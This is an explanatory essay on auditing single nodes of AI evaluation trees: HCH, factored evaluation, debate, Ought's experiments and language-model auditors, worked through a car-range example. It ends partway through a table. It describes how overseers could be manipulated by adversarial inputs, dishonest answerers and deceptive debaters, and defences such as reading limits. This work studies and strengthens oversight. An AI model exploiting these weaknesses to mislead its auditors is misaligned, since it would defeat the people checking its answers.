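# Missing context and ambiguous answers when auditing one node of an evaluation tree

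## What the auditor of a single node sees and has to decide

An evaluation tree is a large judgement split into smaller questions, where the answer to each question depends on the answers to the questions below it. AI safety researchers became interested in such trees because training and checking an AI system normally requires a person who can tell good output from bad, and for some tasks nobody can. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) count economic policy and the security of a large computer network among the tasks "beyond human scale". They propose that a person facing a hard question think of useful subquestions, have copies of an AI model answer them, and work out an answer from the replies. The model then learns to predict the person's answers, which makes it more helpful in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested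 this on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person, and they acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up real-world questions.

A node is one question in the tree, together with its answer and the smaller questions and answers that answer is based on. A node directly below another is its child, and the upper node is the parent. A child's answer is a subanswer. The auditor is the person or model who judges whether a single node's answer follows from the smaller questions and answers.

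The idealised version of the scheme is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Some copies have to answer unaided, or no work gets done. One reader of the post suggested that Hugh answer easy questions directly and split up only those that are too complicated. Another asked what a finite version could do with ten levels of people, each allowed one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it might start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if people could also pass along references to material they had not read, but he added that most people are less optimistic.

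Ought, a nonprofit that tested these ideas on human participants, first had them split up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which people split up the work of judging an answer someone else has already produced. Checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one, and an expert who can already write a good answer doesn't need a tree to write it. In Ought's experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two answers to a question about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to deceive. Each follow-up question the judge asked became a new problem of the same kind for a different judge.

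Trees of this shape have since become common in software. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that OpenAI's Codex can start child sessions and return their results to a parent, and that Anthropic's Claude Code can call subagents.

### Why audit one node and not everything beneath it

Auditors check single nodes because evaluating a whole tree takes too much work. One of Ought's trees ran for more than two months, took 195 assignments from 22 participants on 42 subquestions, and still produced no answer at the top. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses trees of grading criteria for attempts to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The trees have 8,316 criteria at the bottom, and an expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt, although each criterion alone should take an expert who knows the paper under 15 minutes. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with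 Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries until one covered the whole book. They estimated that having people read the whole book for every judgement would cost over 50 times as much, so they picked single nodes out of trees with about 200 passages each, and labelers wrote or compared summaries for those nodes alone.

Checking a single node is useful because of a simple induction. If every answer at the bottom of the tree is true, and every answer higher up follows from its subanswers, then the answer at the top is true. An auditor who examines one node tests one step of that reasoning. Each step has to be reliable, though. In the book experiment, labelers scored whole-book summaries significantly lower than the output of any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors that accumulate from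 level to level.

The number of nodes an auditor has to visit depends on how easily a few wrong subanswers could change the parent's answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work this out for a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice defends a claim by splitting it into sub-claims, Bob picks one to pursue, and they repeat this until a human judges the last one directly. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she says support the claim, his chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

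The inverse of that probability, here 4, is the sensitivity *ρ* of the step. Over *d* levels, Bob finds a flaw with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>, so on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* repetitions are enough, where *n* is the length of the original question. Reading the full tree takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps if each node has *q* children. With 99 children and three levels, *q*<sup>*d*</sup> is 970,299, while *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> is 64 before the logarithmic factor. This saving disappears if Alice claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, because a single bad paper then reverses the result. Under the protocol, Bob therefore wins outright if he can show that a step is this fragile.

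### The audit packet

The audit packet is everything the auditor of a node gets to read. In its basic form it contains:

- the node's question;
- each child's question, with the subanswer that came back;
- the node's answer.

Christiano and colleagues store a transcript for each question their human (or stand-in program) handles. It contains the question, each subquestion with its answer, and the final answer (*Q*, *Q*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Q*<sub>*k*</sub>, *A*<sub>*k*</sub>, *A*).

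The packet leaves out how each child reached its subanswer, every node below the children, the neighbouring branches, the question that the node's own parent was trying to settle, and any documents that the answerers consulted. Often the node's answerer worked under much the same restriction. In the models that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, a child's scratch work stays in the complete record, but only the answer passes into the parent's context. Under the basic rule in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the parent also loses the text of its question after the child returns, though a variant keeps both the question and the answer. An auditor needs both, since a bare "520 km" could be a measurement, a promise or a target.

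Designers can also give the auditor more context. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a parent commits to written success criteria before the child starts, so that nobody can fit the criteria to the result. An auditor who had those criteria would know something of what the parent wanted from the child. The judge in *PaperBench*, a language model, gets a far bigger packet for each criterion at the bottom of the tree: the research paper, the full set of criteria, and the ten files from the attempt that look most relevant. For a criterion about written code, the judge sees the source code but not the results of running it, and for a criterion about results, the reverse. Limits on characters or minutes determine how much an auditor can usefully read.

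Nobody audits the upper nodes of a *PaperBench* tree during grading. The people who wrote the criteria wrote them so that satisfying all of a node's children would satisfy the node, and a program averages the scores up the tree. That works when someone can spend weeks on each tree beforehand, as Starace and colleagues did with help from the original papers' authors. A tree that an AI system builds for each new question has no such guarantee, so its upper nodes need an auditor.

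### The auditor's question

The auditor only has to decide whether the answer follows if the subanswers are true. Whoever audits the children decides whether the subanswers are in fact true. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked judges nearly the same question about arguments concerning film reviews. The judges saw a claim with its subclaims and some quotations offered in rebuttal, but no other step of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim was "assuming all of the subclaims are true". Ought accepted a claim only if the judges passed every step in its tree.

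Suppose a node's question is whether a car meets its range requirement. One child looks up the requirement and returns "500 km required". The other looks up the test result and returns "520 km achieved". The node returns "yes, by 20 km". The auditor reads two short subanswers and a correct subtraction, and passes the step.

However, the requirement was for −7 °C, and the car covered its 520 km at 23 °C. At −7 °C it went 390 km, 110 km short of the requirement. The conclusion is therefore false, even though both subanswers are true and the step looks valid.

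### Two conditions for trusting the verdict

Two conditions have to hold before a verdict on one node is worth relying on, and they can fail separately.

The auditor's verdict is **stable** if it would not change after the auditor saw the rest of the tree, including the documents that its answerers consulted. The auditor still assumes that the subanswers are true, so learning that one is false does not make the verdict unstable. The verdict is unstable only if the new material would change whether the answer follows.

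**Shared reading.** The same reading of a subanswer must make the subanswer true and the parent's step valid. If "520 km achieved" means 520 km at 23 °C, the subanswer is true, but the parent's subtraction compares two different things. If it means 520 km at −7 °C, the subtraction is sound, but the subanswer is false. No reading meets both requirements.

In the car example, both conditions fail. The specification and the test report give the temperatures, so an auditor who saw these documents would withdraw the verdict. Small changes to the example can make one condition hold without the other.

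Suppose first that the children had returned "500 km required at −7 °C" and "520 km achieved at −7 °C", and that both were true. Parent and child now understand the figures in the same way, so shared reading holds. But an amendment in another branch of the tree also requires the car to manage 450 km at −7 °C after 100,000 km of driving, and it managed only 430 km. Stability fails because the car does not meet its range requirement, even though the subanswers are still true and their meaning has not changed.

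Suppose the step has only the bare figures "500 km required" and "520 km achieved", and no document in the tree mentions a temperature. The temperatures appear only in a contract annex and a laboratory logbook that none of the answerers opened. An auditor could read the entire tree and pass the step again. That verdict would be wrong, because the child's figure is true only at 23 °C, and reading more of the tree would not change it.

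Stability fails in real experiments too. In Ought's film-review study, some quotations made a false claim look more than 60% likely to readers who would have put it below 10% after reading the whole review. For example, quotations calling a film's characters "kids" and "brats" suggested that it featured high-school activists, but the review used those words for immature people in their twenties. A short rebuttal could not easily correct the impression, because the evidence was scattered through the review. The ambiguity of the words was part of the problem, so this is not purely a case of missing context. Wu and colleagues report a similar error with *Pride and Prejudice*, in a passage where a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model, working from a short passage, wrote that it was for her hand in marriage. Labelers were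 told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so they would have had little reason to object.

Safety engineers met both problems before AI researchers did. An assurance case is a tree of claims and evidence that a system is safe. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) hold that belief in its conclusion is justified only when no credible doubt remains that would change it. This is close to stability, except that the search for doubts extends beyond the tree. They also describe evidence that is true but concerns the wrong thing. Suppose engineers want to show that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed, is sound, and they offer its good record on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, that record is not evidence of how the oracle performs on the changed ones. The same problem arises when a range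 at 23 °C is offered as evidence of the range at −7 °C.

Mathematical models of debate have so far left out this gap. Li and colleagues define a "one-step aggregator" as a procedure that returns the right answer for the parent whenever it receives the right answers to the sub-problems. In their model, each sub-problem is a string of symbols with exactly one correct answer, so a child and a parent cannot understand it differently. The aggregator may refuse a split that is hard to verify, even a correct one, and an auditor could use this freedom to reject unclear subquestions. But someone still has to notice that a subquestion is unclear, which is easy to miss in a question like "What range did the car achieve?"

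### Telling this failure from a reasoning error or a false subanswer

Three versions of the car example end in the same false "yes", for different reasons.

| What the node rests on | Are the subanswers true? | Does "yes" follow? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "500 km required", "480 km achieved", both at −7 °C | Yes | No | In the node's own reasoning |
| "500 km required at −7 °C", "520 km achieved at −7 °C", when the car managed 390 km | The test result is false | Yes | In the child that reported the test |
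| "500 km required", "520 km achieved", at different temperatures | Yes | Only if both figures are for one temperature | Between child and parent |

A plain reasoning error is visible in the packet, though auditors can miss it. In one of Ought's trees, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims showed that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. None showed that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this error, though they had the information to spot it.

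If the only problem is a false subanswer, the auditor should pass the step, because the error was made lower in the tree. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) separate these cases when they grade solutions to mathematics problems. A step that is wrong in itself is a "native error". A valid step with at least one incorrect premise is an "accumulation error". Any other step is correct. On its face, the car node would count as correct, since its premises are true and its arithmetic is sound.

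*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different convention. It marks a later step as incorrect if that step uses an earlier mistake to advance the argument. If one step wrongly reports a dog's bark and the next relies on the bark to choose an answer, both are marked incorrect. The second step would pass under the auditor's question, so error rates from the two conventions are not comparable.

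A verdict of "does not follow" needs the same care. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps that failed a logical check after a program translated them from English into formal logic. The human reasoning was flawed in 21 of them, for instance because it omitted a required condition. The translation was wrong in 11, and the dataset's annotations were wrong in 7.

The auditor has to guess which unstated conditions matter, and the packet may give no hint that temperature is one of them. The car failure could still be called a reasoning error, since a careful answerer would never compare two ranges without asking about the conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby would partly agree, because they want the subclaims to guarantee the conclusion. Where the subclaims do not, the argument needs an extra "side claim", here that both figures refer to the same temperature, and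 a strict auditor could fail the node for lacking one. But range also depends on speed, load, wind and battery age, and an auditor who demanded a side claim for each would reject nearly every step in nearly every tree.

This is why the fault can pass through a tree in which everyone has done a reasonable job. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* raises the general worry that the whole can go wrong even though each person acts sensibly on what they can see and does nothing that looks like a mistake locally. It suggests letting people inspect the wider tree, or letting a child ask its parent which unit would be most useful. A child that had asked its parent about temperature would have returned 390 km.

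## Setting how much the auditor may read

The car's auditor would have caught the error by opening two documents, so a rule against opening them needs a justification. HCH-style schemes apply such a rule to everyone in the tree, answerers as well as auditors. The simplest reason is that human attention is scarce. In its taxonomy, Ought imagines a worker who has 15 minutes for a short task, and asks what a mechanism could do with *n* calls to such workers. The hope is that for any task, and any achievable quality of answer, some finite *n* is enough. A harder problem would then take more people, but no one would need to understand all of it.

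Short tasks also make better training data. A model that learns to imitate people needs a record of what they knew when they acted, and someone who has worked on a problem for a month knows a great deal that they never wrote down. In a May 2018 talk, Ought proposed giving each question to a different person for about 15 minutes and showing them only the question and the answers to any subquestions they asked. Nobody can then build up private knowledge, so the record contains whatever led to an action. When the text each person sees is short, the same text also comes up repeatedly, and a program can reuse one person's action each time. Ought expected short messages to make automation easier, but guessed that the best length was at least slightly more than the sentence or two in its examples.

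### Protection from harmful inputs

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano gives a reason to limit how much each person reads, which would hold even if attention were unlimited. Some messages, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project, might make a person stop cooperating. He calls these attacks. Adding people is no defence, since ten copies of him would all fall for the same argument. But if the group breaks every message into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, nobody reads an attack.

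The argument needs a measure of simplicity, so Christiano imagines asking a person to pick queries at random, by any sensible method. If *μ*(*Q*) is the probability of picking query *Q*, its complexity is *k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*), so more probable queries are simpler. Half of the time, the person picks a query by thinking of another one and taking one of the *N* subqueries that would come up in answering it. A subquery that could have come from many parents *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> therefore has a probability of at least Σ*μ*(*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (2*N*). It is simpler than its actual parent if that parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the possible parents' total probability.

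"When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. With *N* = 16 the threshold is 1/32, so each subquery has to throw away about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano is sure this is not the right definition and expects a better one.

This result is awkward for an auditor because the protection comes from subquestions that reveal little about the question above them, and a subquestion like that led the child in the car example to report a range at the wrong temperature. "What range did the car achieve?" could have a thousand different parents, but adding "at −7 °C" leaves far fewer. By Christiano's measure, making a question specific enough to judge alone therefore gives up some security.

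The measure also implies a very tight limit on reading. One person who writes a query every 30 seconds can try about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people can try two million. Christiano thinks that if they look for likely attacks instead of sampling at random, they could cover the equivalent of 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>) random queries. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10<sup>8</sup> queries to contain no attack, but unsafe relying on a set of 10<sup>30</sup>. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, converts that range into roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. He calls a person under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as they can.

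A low-bandwidth overseer loses some human abilities. Christiano takes an example from Wei Dai in which a sentence must be translated but no translator may see all of it. The quality falls, and after enough rounds the system may contain no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace anyone who only ever sees a finite set of inputs. A task that seems impossible for a large collection of lookup tables should also seem impossible for low-bandwidth overseers.

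Christiano was more hopeful after playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what an image shows. One debater says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports the claim about the ears by citing the angle between two lines. The argument continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

Ought's experiments used much looser limits. Judges who could read 650 characters saw over 100 words, and even a 400-character limit allows about 70. Experiments with limits this loose can test whether people can split up a piece of work, but the limits don't provide the protection Christiano wanted.

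### Time, characters, questions and calls

A designer can limit the time spent at a node, the characters that go in and out, the number of subquestions, or the total work in the branch below. A time limit restricts thinking as well as reading, and slow readers get through less than fast ones. A character limit restricts how much there is to read but leaves people time to think.

A cap on subquestions and a character limit together set the size of the largest packet an auditor may have to read. If a node has *q* children and no question or answer may exceed *c* characters, the basic packet has at most 2(*q* + 1)*c* characters. With three children and 100 characters per message, that is 800. To allow seven children in the same 800 characters, the designer has to cut each message to 50, and people may well leave out conditions to fit. In the car example, though, the children left out the temperatures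 because nobody had told them that temperature mattered. They had enough space, since adding "at −7 °C" to "500 km required" takes only nine characters.

A call budget limits how large a branch can grow. In the version Ought describes, each node starts with a number of calls to human workers. An answerer who asks a subquestion sets the maximum number of those calls the child may use. The child's reply comes with the number it used, and the parent's budget goes down by that amount. For example, if a node has 20 calls and offers 8 to the child that looks up the test result, and the child uses 5, the parent has 15 left. The budget affects what a person can find out, though it doesn't directly affect how much they read. A child with one call can look up a range, while a child with eight could also ask how the laboratory measured it.

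If the clock stops while a node waits for its children, the answerer gets extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of a time limit. Ought preferred to stop the clock but also hand the node to a new person after each reply, with only the notes on the page to go on. Whatever the first person remembered but did not write down is lost, which helps the auditor because everything the second person inherited is in writing.

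### Ninety seconds or 400 characters

Ought tried time limits first. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, using a web application called Mosaic that showed each participant one workspace (the page for working on a single node) at a time. Each session had 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 hours of work. Participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, in all but one session. All but the last session had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

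The time limits made people split up the questions. They also made people frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the problems harder than they needed to be. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each workspace could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This was an impression from exploratory sessions, not a measured comparison of the two kinds of limit.

Working through a tree also added a lot of work in these sessions. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and no budget limit, who answered the subquestions that would teach the least about splitting up work. The participants had not yet settled whether someone with a time budget should use all of it or hand back any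 time they couldn't use well. Ought believed that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

Character limits also suit an audit because the auditor can read exactly the text the answerer had. With a time limit, nobody can reconstruct what a stranger took in during 90 seconds.

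### Pointers

A small packet can give access to much more text than it contains, because it can include pointers. A pointer is a reference to material that a reader may open, or pass on without reading. Suppose the parent's question is "Did the car in [test report] meet [specification]?", where the square brackets mark pointers. The answerer sees the sentence but neither document. They write a subquestion, "What range does [specification] require?", and the child who receives it opens the pointer. If the document is long, the child sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, and can read on or pass the rest to somebody else. In this way, people who may each read only a few hundred characters can together summarise a book.

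Opening a pointer uses some of the reading budget, and the reader has to decide whether to open it based on its label. If the answerer opened a pointer, its text belongs in the auditor's packet, because the answer may depend on it. If the answerer passed the pointer on unopened, their step has to be right whatever the pointer contains, so the auditor can judge the step without reading the text. Ought notes that a program can then reuse the answerer's action for anything the pointer might contain.

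An unopened pointer can also easily hide a mismatch. "Subtract [required range] from [achieved range]" looks valid for any two numbers, and the temperatures are inside the unopened pointers. A designer could let the auditor open pointers that the answerer left closed. This works only if nobody can change the contents in the meantime. Ought's preferred kind of pointer meets this condition because it leads to data that never changes.

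### Follow-up messages and questions about the nodes above

In the basic version of HCH, a parent gets one answer from each child and cannot ask a follow-up question. In a variant called strong HCH, the parent can send the child further messages. Each reply comes with a pointer to the child as it was after replying, and the parent sends its next message to that pointer. The parent can also go back to an earlier pointer and ask a different question of the child as it was before the later messages. In the car example, the parent receives "520 km achieved", asks "At what temperature?", and learns that it was 23 °C. It then asks for the range at −7 °C, gets 390 km, and changes its answer to no.

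Each message uses up calls and characters. The packet also grows, because the auditor has to read the conversation from the start to understand an answer like "23 °C". Nobody can save a human answerer's state of mind and resume it later, so Ought would have somebody else answer the follow-up from the notes in the workspace. If the notes don't mention the temperature, that person has to look it up again or guess what the first answerer meant. A parent who can keep talking to one capable child may also stop splitting questions up, which would leave no tree to audit.

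A child can look upward as well. In Ought's example of the missing unit, it could do so in four steps:

1. The child gives a command, "reflect", which returns a pointer to the tree of workspaces, including the nodes above.
2. Without opening the pointer, the child passes it to a helper and asks which unit the parent needs.
3. The helper opens the parent's workspace, reads the question there and replies "kilometres".
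4. The child gives its answer in kilometres, having read one word about the rest of the tree.

The child's packet stays small because the helper's question and reply look like those of any other subquestion. But the helper relied on the nodes above, so whoever audits the helper needs access to them too. This keeps the child's audit local by moving the reading to the helper's node. Ought adds that people may find it as hard to reason about a large tree in small pieces as to solve the original problem that way, in which case this tool would fail when they most needed it.

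Temperature is also harder to ask about than units. Anyone who reports a distance knows that it needs a unit, but nothing reminds the child about temperature, and pointers, follow-ups and upward queries all depend on somebody suspecting that something is missing. The parent's workspace wouldn't help, because the other child returned only "500 km required". A helper would have to go down into the neighbouring branch to find the −7 °C in the specification. If the two children work at the same time, the parent doesn't even have the 500 km yet.

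### Relay: everything in view, ten minutes to read it

Ought's Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, let players see everything and limited only their time. The players were programmers working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems solved by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left both to a player who had not seen the work. Ought first counted 98 people who signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems in about 47 hours of work. Its final count was 103 people and 48 hours. The players solved four problems.

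The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about the digits of numbers. A line of code that recorded the first digit of a number wrongly survived to the end and probably contributed to the failure. Every later player could have read that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake. The players had more context than they could use in the time, rather than too little, and an auditor with a very large packet and a short deadline should expect the same problem.

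One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a task that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also found it helpful to write tests for parts of the code and to spend some of their time preparing for the next player's turn.

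Ought had not rigorously compared Relay with one person working alone, its players were inexperienced at this way of working, and some could not have solved the problems under any conditions. It therefore concluded only that Relay with such players is probably less efficient. The totals support this caution, since 48 hours over 40 problems is an average of 72 minutes each, and Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Many of the chains stopped before even an efficient team could have finished.

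### The dispute over Relay

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in an essay that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that in the end somebody would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would expect this. His example was a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them. He argued that if people split up thinking this badly in ordinary work, schemes that depend on splitting it up are unlikely to succeed.

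Wei Dai replied that companies are a poor guide to HCH. According to economic theories of why firms are inefficient, most of the inefficiency would disappear if everyone had the same goals. HCH also has, in theory, unlimited free labour, so the work of explaining things carefully need not be prohibitive. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought that Wentworth was too confident or had not explained himself fully.

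Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported this with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what each could do, until they agreed that anyone who took a risk would pay the house a fixed price for it. Nobody was being selfish, but they had still needed a way to pass on information.

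Another reply concerned the effort of teaching people to work together. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but the nodes of an AI system can all run the same model, so designers can work out one elaborate procedure and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people. Before anyone had played Relay, the researcher who made the point had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for a hard puzzle, but would have been more hopeful about 30.

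On the narrower question of missing context, Wentworth's argument is stronger than Dai's. Everyone in the car example is honest and wants the right answer, yet the temperature is still left out. Free labour would help only if someone used it to ask about test conditions. However, Relay is weak evidence about trees. Its players took turns adding to a single body of work, and nobody had to divide it into separate questions. They also had to produce solutions, whereas an auditor only has to check one step of an existing solution.

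### When the auditor is a language model

Language models can now read enough at once to remove one of the original reasons for a tight limit. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models that accept between 200,000 and about a million tokens at once, where a token is a word or part of a word. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long. Many evaluation trees would fit within these models' limits in full, including their documents.

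How well a model uses such a long text depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) note in *Recursive Language Models* that leading models can reliably find a single planted fact in over a million tokens, but struggle at far shorter lengths when the answer depends on nearly every line. When the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on texts of only 32,000 tokens. An auditor who already suspects a temperature mismatch has an easy task, because it can search for temperatures. Noticing without such a lead that two figures somewhere in the tree don't belong together is harder, because it depends on comparing pairs.

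Tests from 2026 on other models show a similar pattern. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but models got worse at tracking a changing state. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, mostly at 128,000 tokens. The leading models did fairly well on several of the basic tasks, but their performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. Newer models may perform well for longer.

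Longer inputs can lead a model to invent more answers, which would be particularly harmful in an audit because an auditor that invents a test condition could fail a sound step or pass a bad one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them were less accurate at the longer length. Most also invented more answers about things the documents didn't contain. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from about 3% to 12%.

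An auditor that only has to answer pass or fail can still become less accurate as it reads more text. *General Decision Models* (2026) studied a model called Jev that chooses from a fixed set of options. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000, and it made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

Cost still matters. For three openly available models, Belcak and colleagues found that each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. When they had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol condense their working history frequently, the models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks. Even a 16,000-token window holds about 12,000 words, some 170 times as much text as Ought's 400 characters.

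Condensing is risky when nobody knows in advance which details matter. A summary of the car's test report would surely keep the 520 km and might easily drop the 23 °C. Zhang and colleagues compared summarising with other ways of reading, and their results for GPT-5 show how much depends on the task:

| How GPT-5 read the material | Questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Answer depends on nearly every line (131,000 tokens) | Answer depends on nearly every pair of entries (32,000 tokens) |
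|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.0 (too long to fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With a keyword search tool | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Summarising whenever the context filled up | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursively, one level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursively, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

A much smaller model wrote the summaries in that comparison, which may partly explain why summarising did worse than Belcak and colleagues' work would suggest.

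Recursive reading is close to Ought's idea of a pointer. The system stores the text outside the model and at first gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes short programs that open parts of the text and send them to other models with a question. On the task with pairs of entries, one level of sub-calls cost an average of $0.33 per question, compared with $0.16 for reading everything at once. Recursion was not always necessary, since a coding agent that could open the documents as files scored 94.0 on the first task, slightly more than any recursive version. The same agent scored only 4.8 on the task with pairs.

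An auditor that worked this way could reach the whole tree while reading only a little at a time, and its programs would leave a record of what it opened. But its verdict would depend on subanswers from other models, each given only a fragment of the tree. If one of them reports "520 km achieved" without the temperature, the auditor is missing the same information as the parent it is checking.

Some working systems still limit how much their judges read. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects facts about which software healthcare organisations use. A panel of models checks each candidate against nine fixed criteria and reads at most 6,000 characters. The designers chose narrow tasks because a model's output gets worse as it has to read or report more. One model stitched together 15% of its quotations from separate passages when it had to report four to seven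 relations in a single call, compared with 6% when it reported one. Even so, the paper suggests letting the panel read more as a possible fix.

Christiano's concern about attacks also grows with longer inputs, because a dishonest answerer has far more room to work with in a packet of a million tokens than in one of 38 words. For the car, a designer can give a model auditor both the specification and the test report, which are short and obviously relevant. In a tree with hundreds of such documents, the auditor has to choose which ones to open, often with little to guide it except the wording of the node's question.

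## Writing a question that can be judged on its own

The child in the car example was asked only "What range did the car achieve?" and gave a true answer. The easiest way to prevent its mistake is to write a self-contained question. A question is self-contained if a competent reader can understand it, and judge an answer to it, without the rest of the tree.

### Making a sentence stand alone

Language researchers call this kind of rewriting decontextualisation. *Get the gist?* (2023) credits the term to Parikh and colleagues in 2020 and distinguishes it from summarising. A summary often depends on the query that prompted it, but a decontextualised sentence has to make sense on its own.

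*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence *s*′ as a valid rewrite of a sentence *s* in context *c* if a reader can interpret *s*′ with no context and *s*′ is true in exactly the circumstances in which *s* was true in *c*. The paper's example comes from a Wikipedia article on Croatian football: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite replaces "Their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

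Annotators replaced pronouns and vague descriptions, completed partial names, deleted connecting words such as "therefore", and added phrases that limit a noun or the whole sentence. About 7% of the 200 examples that the researchers analysed by hand needed a phrase that limits the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". In the car question, "at −7 °C" would be such a phrase.

In the training set of 11,290 Wikipedia sentences, 31% already stood alone and 60% did so after editing. Annotators judged that minor changes couldn't fix the other 9%, often because the sentence came from the middle of a story. They spent an average of four minutes on each sentence. In a pilot study, news and literary writing proved much harder than Wikipedia, and technical Wikipedia articles were harder than popular ones. Questions about a vehicle contract would probably be harder too.

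A rewrite that meets the definition keeps what a sentence states but can lose what it implies. Suppose Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies that its best result was reaching the 2018 final. Jon means no, but a valid rewrite of his reply can lose the "no". The parent node in an evaluation tree depends on that answer, so the question should ask for a yes or no. Choi and colleagues also assume that the time and place of reading stay the same, so they leave "thus far" unchanged. An auditor may read a question months after it was written, so the question should include a date.

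### Rewriting the car question

The same edits work for questions, with some additions:

1. Replace pronouns, partial names and phrases like "the car" with full names.
2. State the time, the place and the population, meaning the people, objects or test runs that the answer should cover.
3. State the conditions under which the answer has to hold.
4. Give the units, and define any term that two competent readers might measure differently.
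5. Say what the answer is for and what form it should take, including what to reply if there is no answer.

Suppose the car is a prototype called the Arden E2, and a laboratory tested it in March 2026. In the table, "−7" and "°C" count as separate words.

| Step | The question after this step | Words added | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What range did the car achieve? | – | 6 |
| 1. Names | What range did the Arden E2 prototype achieve? | 2 | 8 |
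| 2. Time, place, population | What range did the Arden E2 prototype achieve in the March 2026 laboratory tests? | 6 | 14 |
| 3. Conditions | What range did the Arden E2 prototype achieve in the March 2026 laboratory tests at −7 °C? | 3 | 17 |
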